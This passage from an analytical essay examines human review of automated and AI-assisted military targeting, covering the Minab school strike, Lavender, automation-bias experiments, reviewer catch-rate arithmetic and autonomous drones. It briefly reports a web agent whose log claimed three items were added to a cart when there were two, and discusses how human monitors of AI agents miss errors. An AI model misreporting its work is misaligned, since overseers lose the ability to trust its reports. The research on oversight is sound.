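The full investigation supports the point about training. The *Gettysburg* had spent nearly 60% of its time at sea away from the *Truman*, and an official complained that the group had sailed together for only two days. Nobody on the cruiser effectively provided what the Navy calls "forceful backup", which means speaking up when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. But even well-trained sailors would have lacked one of their best checks, because the IFF system was faulty. A reader of the summary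 could miss this and conclude that better training alone would have prevented the accident.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, came closer to combining the two causes when he wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the condition of the equipment and the group's lack of proficiency. He thought a correct assessment would have led to a "questioning attitude". The Navy removed the *Gettysburg*'s captain in January 2025 but blacked out many of the conclusions about accountability in the public version.

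### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. American databases still listed the site as part of a military base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The building had stood in the same place for years, and the school had its own website, according to Military Times. Nobody had to identify a fast-moving object or guess a pilot's intentions.

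The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of what is known about it comes from Bloomberg, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials anonymously. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes Bloomberg's findings in detail. Other news outlets have also repeated these findings, which is not independent confirmation.

Satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. In 2019 some American intelligence analysts noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database for choosing targets. That database kept the old classification for seven more years.

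*The New York Times* reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image. Either the officials' imagery was older than reported, or someone failed to recognise what it showed.

The outdated classification then entered Maven, the military's targeting platform, which helped produce the list of targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. If they took the lack of a warning to mean that the data was sound, they made much the same mistake as the Patriot crew that relied on the lack of a transponder signal.

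According to NDTV, a Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that nothing showed the company's software to be at fault, and that the company had no duty to vouch for the data in Maven or to find flaws in the intelligence. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that military users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise.

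According to Hindustan Times, Palantir added a function after the strike that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. This suggests that an automatic check was technically possible, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, since a company can add a function it never promised. The check could have caught the error at Minab only if it had access to the 2019 notes or to newer images.

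Military Times cites former officials who blamed people, not AI, because people had supplied the outdated data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people always make the final decisions about what to attack. These statements are compatible with Bloomberg's account. Although the software did not create the false record, people who trusted the software had less reason to check the record themselves.

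The Pentagon had also reduced the staff whose job was to look for such errors. According to NDTV, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm prevention staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. No such specialist reviewed the Minab site. The rules didn't require a review, but officials thought a review could have reduced the risk to civilians.

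The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At half an hour per target and 12 hours a day, one specialist would need about 42 days to review 1,000 targets, and ten would need a little over four. Even the original team would therefore have had to start several days early or review only the riskiest sites. A building beside a base, on land that had changed use, would have been a sensible one to review first.

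Officials said that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack had left less time to finalise targets. But the United States chose when to start the war. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit targets planned in advance was different from hurrying while under attack. Unlike a Patriot crew, which may die if it waits, the planners could have removed one doubtful building from the first day's list and hit it later if it proved to be military.

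The reported number of deaths varies. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported in March that at least 168 people had died, more than 100 of them under 12. In June ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reported more than 165 deaths. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* later reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. These figures don't strictly contradict one another, because 168 is more than both 165 and 150.

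A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to NDTV, the mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". Officials said the Pentagon's own report had been almost complete for months, but The Straits Times reported in October that senior officials intended to hold it back at least until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Until it publishes the report, outsiders can't tell how much investigators blame the database, the staff cuts, the hurry or the reliance on Maven.

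### Twenty seconds for each name

People reportedly remained in the loop when Israel used its Lavender system, but they had little to do. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that Lavender had at one point marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The system used surveillance data on Gaza's population to rate how likely each person was to belong to an armed group.

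According to the officers, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after a sample check suggested that about 90% of the names were right. If that rate had held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 names would have been wrong. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The reasoning was that the armed groups had no women in such roles, so a woman's name had to be a mistake. Even if done perfectly, this check would not catch a male civilian whom Lavender had wrongly marked as a militant.

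The officers could have caught more errors by examining the intelligence behind each name, but they told Abraham that the army did not require this and that they treated the machine's output "as if it were a human decision". One person can approve 180 names an hour at 20 seconds each, but could review only six at ten minutes each.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Officers under pressure could have ignored those rules, but outsiders have no records that would show whether they did.

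### What made a check effective

The table compares the evidence and time available in each case:

| Case | Evidence that could expose the error | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning, 1979 | Direct reports from satellites and radars | About 10 to 30 minutes | Officers rejected the warning |
| Missile warning, 1980 | Direct sensor reports and conflicting screens | About 10 to 30 minutes | Officers rejected the warning |
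| Petrov, 1983 | The small number of missiles, and later the radars | A few minutes | Petrov rejected the warning |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | The manifest and signals intelligence | Probably hours or days | Officials called off the boarding |
| Tornado, 2003 | Other units' view of the airspace | About a minute | The crew fired |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Other radars and satellites | Probably a few minutes at most | The battery fired automatically |
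| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | The carrier's knowledge of which jets were still flying | Probably minutes | The cruiser fired twice |
| Minab, 2026 | The notes from 2019 and newer images | Years | The missiles hit the school |
| Lavender | The intelligence behind each name | About 20 seconds in practice | Officers reportedly approved most names |

These cases aren't a fair sample, because most of the errors that people stop go unrecorded. The nuclear warnings are exceptions that became famous because they were so frightening. The table therefore can't show what proportion of errors people stop. The right check is also easier to see afterwards than it was for a crew with many tracks on its screen.

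Even so, nearly all the people who stopped an error had information from outside the faulty part of the system. NORAD's officers could ask the sensor sites, and the officials who stopped the boarding could go back to the original intelligence. Petrov could not get data from a second sensor in time, but he knew something about American strategy that the satellite's computer did not take into account.

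A second source of information did not help if it had failed without anyone noticing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the sailors on the *Gettysburg* both had IFF equipment, but a missing reply could mean either an enemy or a fault. By contrast, a real attack on the scale shown in 1979 would almost certainly have appeared on several sensors, so the lack of detections was strong evidence that there was no attack. A ship could make its IFF more informative by regularly querying an aircraft that it knows to be friendly. If that aircraft does not reply, the crew learns that a missing reply from another aircraft is only weak evidence that it is hostile.

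More time would probably have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because they could have tried to reach another unit. But the people responsible for the Minab target had years and still missed the error, because the analysts who noticed it had no effective way to correct the main database. Rushing at the end made this worse. Petrov needed only a few minutes because he already had reasons to doubt the warning.

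It also mattered whether someone's job included questioning the machine. NORAD's officers were there to judge whether a warning was real. Petrov had the authority to call the warning false, although his superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping the log properly. At Central Command, a civilian-harm specialist could have objected, but the rules allowed planners to go ahead without consulting one. The officers who used Lavender reportedly had the formal power to refuse a name, but little time or encouragement to look for reasons to do so.

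The consequences of a wrong refusal differed too. Petrov risked leaving his country with less time to respond to a nuclear attack, but wrongly confirming the attack could have started the war he feared. The Patriot crew thought they would be killed within a minute if they held fire and the missile was real. Giving such a crew the right to refuse may change little unless they also have protection, such as a second battery that can cover them while they check.

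On the *Gettysburg*, people with good reason to object did not stop the firing quickly. The legal adviser could see that the tracks were friendly, and the pilots were on the radio, but the battle watch captain didn't order a cease-fire. The Navy could reduce such delays by letting anyone who sees a friendly track under attack call an immediate halt, with senior officers deciding afterwards whether to resume. During a real missile attack, a mistaken halt could lead to the loss of the ship, so the crew would have to practise resuming fire as quickly as it stopped.

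## What experiments and arithmetic say about adding a human check

Accident reports leave out most of the mistakes that people catch, but in an experiment researchers can plant mistakes in a machine's proposals and count how many the human reviewer misses. The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops. Reviewers also stop some correct proposals, and the wrongful veto rate is the share of correct proposals they stop.

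### Students with a fallible aid

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied automation bias in the 1990s with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They followed a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka's team warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

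Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and a false prompt for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that had no prompt, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false prompts and caught the other 35% or so, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each false prompt.

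Even so, the aid helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid was right on 88, so the students were hardly more accurate than the machine they were supposed to check. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors.

According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the results should alarm cockpit designers, though the students had only a few minutes of practice and risked only a low score. Coco (2023) notes in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* that pilots in experiments also put too much trust in automated systems, such as engine-fire detectors, even when they knew the systems could fail. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also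 likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. A crew may therefore sincerely give an inquiry a wrong account of what they checked before firing.

### Identifying aircraft in seconds

Military reviewers often have less time than these pilots. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in a 2004 conference paper that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer offers a solution, and time pressure can make this worse. She advised against high levels of automation in time-critical military command. Her paper drew mainly on earlier research and accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Coco also treats the loss of the Tornado as a well-known example of automation bias, though the Patriot crew had little contrary evidence to find.

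In an experiment on planning Tomahawk missile strikes, people used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly.

In a much larger experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) tested whose advice people follow. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each saw ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The algorithm or analyst was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. Horowitz and Kahn also randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct.

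Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which an adviser made a suggestion. They switched more often for a human than for an AI when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when it was still in training. The estimated chance of switching to follow the AI was 19% for people least familiar with AI, 29% for those in the middle and 22% for the most familiar. If familiarity causes this pattern, a short introduction to AI could make soldiers more likely to defer to it, and only longer training would make them more careful.

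Switching can be the right choice, since good judgment here includes knowing when to accept a correction. The participants also had good reason to want advice. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing obscured, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, abandoned their own identification for wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the public. Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect soldiers to perform this task differently from the public, but the result suggests that military selection or training may help. The experiment tested only whether people follow bad advice, and an operator can also go wrong by trusting a machine when it gives no warning.

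### When the combination beats its parts

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, because a single experiment can give a misleading result. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports its results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

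On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger for decisions between fixed options (−0.27), and approving a target is a decision of this kind. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

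The average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One pair of experiments used AI with the same accuracy for two different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
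| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If people and AI made errors independently, a judge who always sided with whichever was right could have reached about 88% accuracy on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People came close to that limit with the birds but fell far short with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine.

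This partly supports Heller's rule that people belong in the loop only when the machine is untrustworthy. It also suggests that human analysts could have improved on Maven in 2024, when they were more accurate than the software. But many people would want a human reviewer even if he made the system less accurate, for example by stopping one attack on a school and three on real launchers.

The experiments also varied so much that the average is a poor forecast for any particular battery. Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested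 the AI by itself. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and people audited only 30 papers at each stage.

### People supervising AI agents

AI agents carry out a series of actions on a computer with little guidance, so a supervisor has to judge a long chain of steps instead of one label. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 employees of a technology company use a web-browsing agent. The people and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. In one case, the agent's log listed three items as added to a shopping cart, and the user believed it, but the cart contained two.

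The team then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, users found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than users of the old display that the agent was right. These estimates are rough because the test was so small. Still, a commander who judged a new display by its users' speed and confidence could easily choose a worse one.

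*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem among 36 people supervising an agent that writes software. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though their success at finding defects varied widely.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human worked with AI agents on three X-ray experiments. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents made, though these appear to be shares of the errors that somebody caught, so the true catch rates would be lower. But the human found a different kind of error, noticing results that made no physical sense, while the agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs. A reviewer who catches few errors can still be valuable if nobody else would have caught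 them.

### Why rare faults are the hardest to catch

Coco explains that a long record of good performance can create a false sense of security, so people watch reliable systems less closely than unreliable ones. Each check that finds nothing also makes the next one seem less worthwhile. A supervisor who rarely sees a fault also gets little practice at recognising one.

Rarity would be a problem even for a reviewer who never got bored. Suppose he scores each proposal for suspicion, using the same bell curves as the airfield's threat scores. Correct proposals average 0 and wrong ones *d*, and he vetoes any that score above a threshold *t*. If a share *p* of the proposals is wrong and he considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes is:

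t = d ÷ 2 + ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d

With *d* = 2.5 and one proposal in ten wrong, the best threshold is 2.13, and the checker catches 64% of the wrong proposals. With one in 1,000 wrong, the best threshold is 4.01, and he catches only 7%. He can tell wrong proposals from right ones equally well in both cases, but when so few are wrong, he needs far more evidence to justify a veto.

If a wrong strike is much worse than a lost one, the human checker should veto more readily than this, but people find that hard to keep up. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search simulated X-ray images of baggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the objects they were looking for when half the bags contained one, but about 30% when one bag in 100 did.

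### 1,000 proposed targets

The following figures are illustrative and don't describe any real weapon. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 targets, a share *p* of them wrong. A reviewer has a catch rate *c* and a wrongful veto rate *v*. He then stops:

wrong strikes: 1,000 × p × c

right strikes: 1,000 × (1 − p) × v

Suppose a reviewer stops 80% of wrong strikes (*c* = 0.8) and 5% of right ones (*v* = 0.05). If 100 of 1,000 targets are wrong, he stops 80 wrong strikes and 45 right ones. If only one of the 1,000 is wrong, he stops an average of 0.8 wrong strikes and about 50 right ones.

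Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let *H* be the harm of a wrong strike and *L* the cost of losing a right one. The review does more good than harm if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the strikes it loses:

p × c × H > (1 − p) × v × L

Dividing both sides by *p* × *c* × *L* gives the break-even condition:

H ÷ L > v(1 − p) ÷ (cp)

The right-hand side is the number of right strikes lost for each wrong one stopped, which is 45 ÷ 80, or about 0.56, in the first case and about 62 in the second. The check is therefore worthwhile with the less accurate machine even if a wrong strike is only a little more than half as bad as a lost right one, but with the more accurate machine a wrong strike has to be at least 62 times as bad.

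If the first machine's reviewer sees only the data that the machine used, his judgment may fail along with the machine's, much as a spare computer fails if it runs the same faulty program. If he catches 10% of the wrong strikes instead of 80%, 90 remain instead of 20. If he still vetoes 5% of the right ones, the break-even ratio rises to 4.5.

There is also an upper limit. If wrong strikes are harmful enough, the ones that the reviewer misses outweigh all the right strikes he approves, and it would be better not to use the machine at all. This happens when *H* ÷ *L* is above (1 − v)(1 − p) ÷ ((1 − c)p). A human check is the best of the three choices only between the two limits:

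| Machine and reviewer | Wrong strikes left | Right strikes lost | Check is best when H ÷ L is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 wrong, reviewer catches 80% | 20 | 45 | between 0.56 and 43 |
| 1 in 1,000 wrong, reviewer catches 80% | 0.2 | about 50 | between 62 and about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10 wrong, reviewer catches 10% | 90 | 45 | between 4.5 and 9.5 |

The weak reviewer in the last row is worth having only when the machine's error rate falls within a narrow range. Below that range, his mistaken vetoes do more harm than his correct ones prevent. Above it, the machine is wrong too often to be choosing targets, even with him checking. His error rates are plausible. The sample check of Lavender's lists reportedly suggested that about a tenth of the names were wrong, and the officers who approved them mostly confirmed that the target was a man.

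Skitka's students fall between the two kinds of reviewer. They stopped about two of the six false prompts and failed to respond correctly to about five of the 88 events that the aid had handled properly. The break-even ratio is therefore roughly 2.4. Some of those five failures were probably slips rather than deliberate vetoes.

The ratio *H* ÷ *L* can differ greatly between weapons. When planners choose buildings before a war, as at Minab, they can usually postpone a doubtful strike with little harm, so *L* is small and even a reviewer who wrongly vetoes many strikes is worth having. When a missile is approaching a crowded base, failing to take a right shot may kill as many people as taking a wrong one, and the ratio may be close to 1. The check would then help with the first machine and do harm with the second. People who agreed on every error rate could still disagree about how many lost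 shots are as bad as one civilian death.

The error rate *p* may also change suddenly. Suppose the accurate machine proposes 1,000 targets a day and gets one wrong each day for 99 days. On the hundredth day, under conditions its designers did not foresee, it gets 500 wrong. Its average error rate is then about 0.6%, which lowers the break-even ratio from 62 to about 10, and more than 80% of the wrong strikes it proposes fall on the last day. Scharre wants a person to stop this kind of run of errors, and the reviewer could be most useful here, provided that he hasn't become used to approving everything over the previous 99 days.

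### What raises the catch rate

In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, some worked alone and others in pairs. Some were told they must verify every prompt, and half saw the word "Verify" on the screen each time. None of these measures significantly reduced errors. The second person may have helped so little because he also had 75 multiplication problems to work on.

Explaining automation bias helped students reject false prompts. Those who had learned about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them followed an average of 2.59 of the six false prompts, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. They therefore caught about 57% of the false prompts, up from about 36%. But the explanation didn't help them notice events the aid had failed to announce, and the experiment measured its effect only in the same session.

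Accidents provide the best support for giving the human checker independent data, since nearly all the people who stopped a false warning or a mistaken attack had some. But having the data is not enough. In Skitka's experiment, students had perfect gauges in front of them and still followed most of the false prompts. Effort also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels that came with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A flight plan that appears beside the track should therefore help more than one that an officer has to request from another unit.

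An army could also add deliberate errors to the proposals, as airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of bags. If it added 20 false targets to 1,000 proposals of which one was really wrong, about 2% would be wrong. The reviewer with *d* = 2.5 who weighs both mistakes equally would then catch 38% of the wrong proposals instead of 7%. In the baggage experiments, short bursts of bags with frequent targets, followed by feedback, helped people find rare targets later. No comparable test on weapons crews seems to be public.

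Seeding would also measure the catch rate. A reviewer who stopped 14 of the 20 false targets would have a measured rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. A month of such tests would narrow that interval. But the planted faults might be easier to spot than real ones. The system would also have to guarantee that approving a false target could never launch anything.

The evidence for giving each reviewer fewer cases is mostly indirect. Coco reports that people are more likely to trust a machine too much when they have to do other tasks while monitoring it. If reviewers have time to examine only 300 of the 1,000 targets properly, choosing them at random and catching 80% of the faults among them would stop 24 of the 100 wrong strikes. Glancing at all 1,000 and catching 10% would stop 10. If the software's confidence scores helped reviewers choose a set of 300 that included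 70 of the wrong targets, the same 80% catch rate would stop 56. But if the software gave its wrong targets high confidence scores, reviewers would examine the wrong cases.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows how much this selection can matter. It cites a test of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. An army that compared weapons only by average accuracy could badly misjudge how many reviewers each would need.

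There is only weak evidence that making reviewers state a reason for each approval helps. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made pilots accountable for their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A reviewer who can write "matches the machine's classification" 200 times a day will probably learn to do so without thinking. Requiring the reason to cite a source the machine did not use might work better, because the reviewer would have to open that source, but this needs testing.

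Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, while a real reviewer may do the job for years. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that reviewers may develop "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying attention to what they approve, and may gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. Their paper is an argument based on other people's research, and nobody has yet shown how much these measures would raise the catch rate of a missile crew after a year on duty.

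## When there is no time or no radio link for a human decision

Second sources, deliberate pauses and smaller workloads all take time, but some crews have only seconds to decide. Other crews launch a weapon that will be out of radio contact by the time it finds a target. Nobody can approve each shot then, so people have to decide beforehand where and for how long the weapon may operate, and what it may attack.

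### A time budget for a ship

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. How far the radar can see depends on the heights of the antenna and the missile, in metres:

horizon in kilometres ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

An antenna 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 27.6 kilometres away. Suppose the crew must destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, their interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, and their equipment needs ten seconds to confirm the track and prepare a launch. The time left for a human decision is then:

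(detection range − interception range) ÷ missile speed − interceptor's flight time − equipment time

These figures are illustrative and don't describe a particular ship:

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection until the missile is 5 km away | 75 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Interceptor's flight time | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Equipment time | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
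| Left for a human decision | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 also had about a minute. Horowitz and Kahn gave some participants ten seconds to identify a single aircraft in a picture.

These times apply only if one missile arrives alone. If four of the slower missiles arrive together, an officer who has to approve each shot has 15 seconds for each. The crew may also want time to fire a second interceptor if the first one misses. If they need five seconds to see whether the first one hit, the minute for approval shrinks to about 47 seconds. To leave time for a second shot at the faster missile, they would have to launch the first interceptor about one second after detection. The equipment would not be ready by then, so a second shot would be impossible even if nobody had to approve the first.

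A higher radar would give much more warning. From an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the horizon for the same missile is about 235 kilometres, which gives 13 minutes for the slower missile and more than four minutes for the faster one. That leaves some time for human decisions, but a ship can't count on always having a radar aircraft nearby.

### Limits in place of approval

Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* reports that at least 30 countries have defensive systems with human-supervised automatic modes, including Aegis and Patriot. The countries use these systems to protect ships, bases and civilians against fast attacks by many aircraft or missiles. The crew are "on the loop", meaning that they turn the automatic mode on and can turn it off. When they have only ten seconds to act, their main decision is whether to turn it on.

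Crews can err either by leaving an automatic weapon on standby or by letting it fire on its own. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, but the crew had left it on standby. In February 1991 the frigate *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, strips of metal that confuse radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

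A crew can make such mistakes less likely by limiting the area the system covers, the kinds of target it may attack and the time it stays in automatic mode. If the system fires at everything that matches its target profile, then:

expected wrong shots = harmless objects entering the area per hour × share that match the profile × hours in automatic mode

Suppose 20 harmless objects an hour enter a large area and one in 1,000 matches a broad target profile. A system left in automatic mode for a full day would fire an average of 0.48 wrong shots, or roughly one every two days. If the crew shrink the area so that only two harmless objects enter per hour, narrow the profile so that one in 10,000 matches, and use automatic mode for only half an hour, the expected number of wrong shots in that half hour is 0.0001.

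The limits work well at sea because few harmless things fly at a warship at 300 metres per second, a few metres above the water. They work less well for a Patriot battery beneath the return route of friendly jets, as in 2003. The limits also make the system more likely to miss a real threat, since a missile that approaches from outside the area or doesn't match the profile will get through.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

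Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. One response, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy, is to let software fly the last part of the attack. An operator finds and marks a target, and the drone keeps following it after jamming cuts the link.

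Earlier drones of this kind needed a pilot to confirm the target in real time, and the software steered only for the last few hundred metres, according to Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei*. In September 2026 tests, Ukraine's defence ministry required drones to lock on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without help from the pilot. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. A civilian could walk into the target area in that time, but the pilot has at least seen the target and its surroundings just beforehand.

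The commercial case for AI guidance is strong. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for this purpose from $150 and claims that it makes drones two to five times as likely to hit. Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but that number depends on how many such drones the army launched as well as how often they hit.

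Militaries can counter jamming without removing the human operator. Hindustan Times reports that Russia turned first to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt, and then to networks in which drones relay one another's signals. However, the cable has to stay intact, and the relays still use radio. A drone that chooses its own target needs no link to an operator, and it sends out no signal that could reveal where its operator is.

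### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. After an investigation, *The New York Times* reported on 24 August that the drone had chosen its final target without a pilot. Its sources were Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

Operators sent the drone, a fixed-wing Molniya, towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. It flew with about five others, and none transmitted radio signals. Near the petrol station, the software selected a target, most likely propane tanks, which it was trained to recognise. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The dead were Tetiana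 Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Investigators recovered Jetson Orin modules, small computers that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Their data was unencrypted, so specialists could read the stored images of the terrain and the code that listed the types of objects to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own and said it did not sell them in Russia.

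Reports differ on where the modules were found. Antena 3 reports that investigators found one in the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* mentions only the wreckage of other Russian drones. If The Insider is right, the evidence that this drone chose its own target is less direct and depends more on the missing antennas, the radio silence and the drone's similarity to the others. The evidence also comes almost entirely from one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS nevertheless considered the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous targeting, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*.

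She called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. Autonomous drones had probably killed people before. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, told the newspaper that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

People made the most important decisions at Zaporizhzhia. They chose to attack a petrol station in a city, trained the software to look for propane tanks, and launched an experimental weapon they could not call back. The software chose only which object to fly at. As far as anyone knows, it didn't mistake a person or an apartment building for a propane tank, so the strike is poor evidence of how often such classifiers are wrong.

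The drone killed these three people because it missed. A pilot with a working video link might have steered round the building, though pilots also hit buildings. He might also have seen people sheltering and turned away, or attacked anyway because his commanders had chosen the petrol station as the target. Nobody could make that choice here, because at 25 metres per second the drone would have taken more than nine minutes to fly the 14 kilometres from the front line, and during that time its operators could learn nothing about who was near the target.

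The operators had limited both the drone's area and its target type, much as a ship's crew does with a missile-defence gun. When such a gun misses over open water, its shots usually hit the sea. The limits on the drone failed to protect anyone because the area was full of civilians, and any error in the drone's flight could kill them.

Ukraine has since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If the sheeting works, a drone may fly on and find another object that resembles a tank, but nobody seems to have published results. Tom's Hardware reports that the city's defences include about 240 miles of anti-drone netting.

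### Whether machine errors outrun correction

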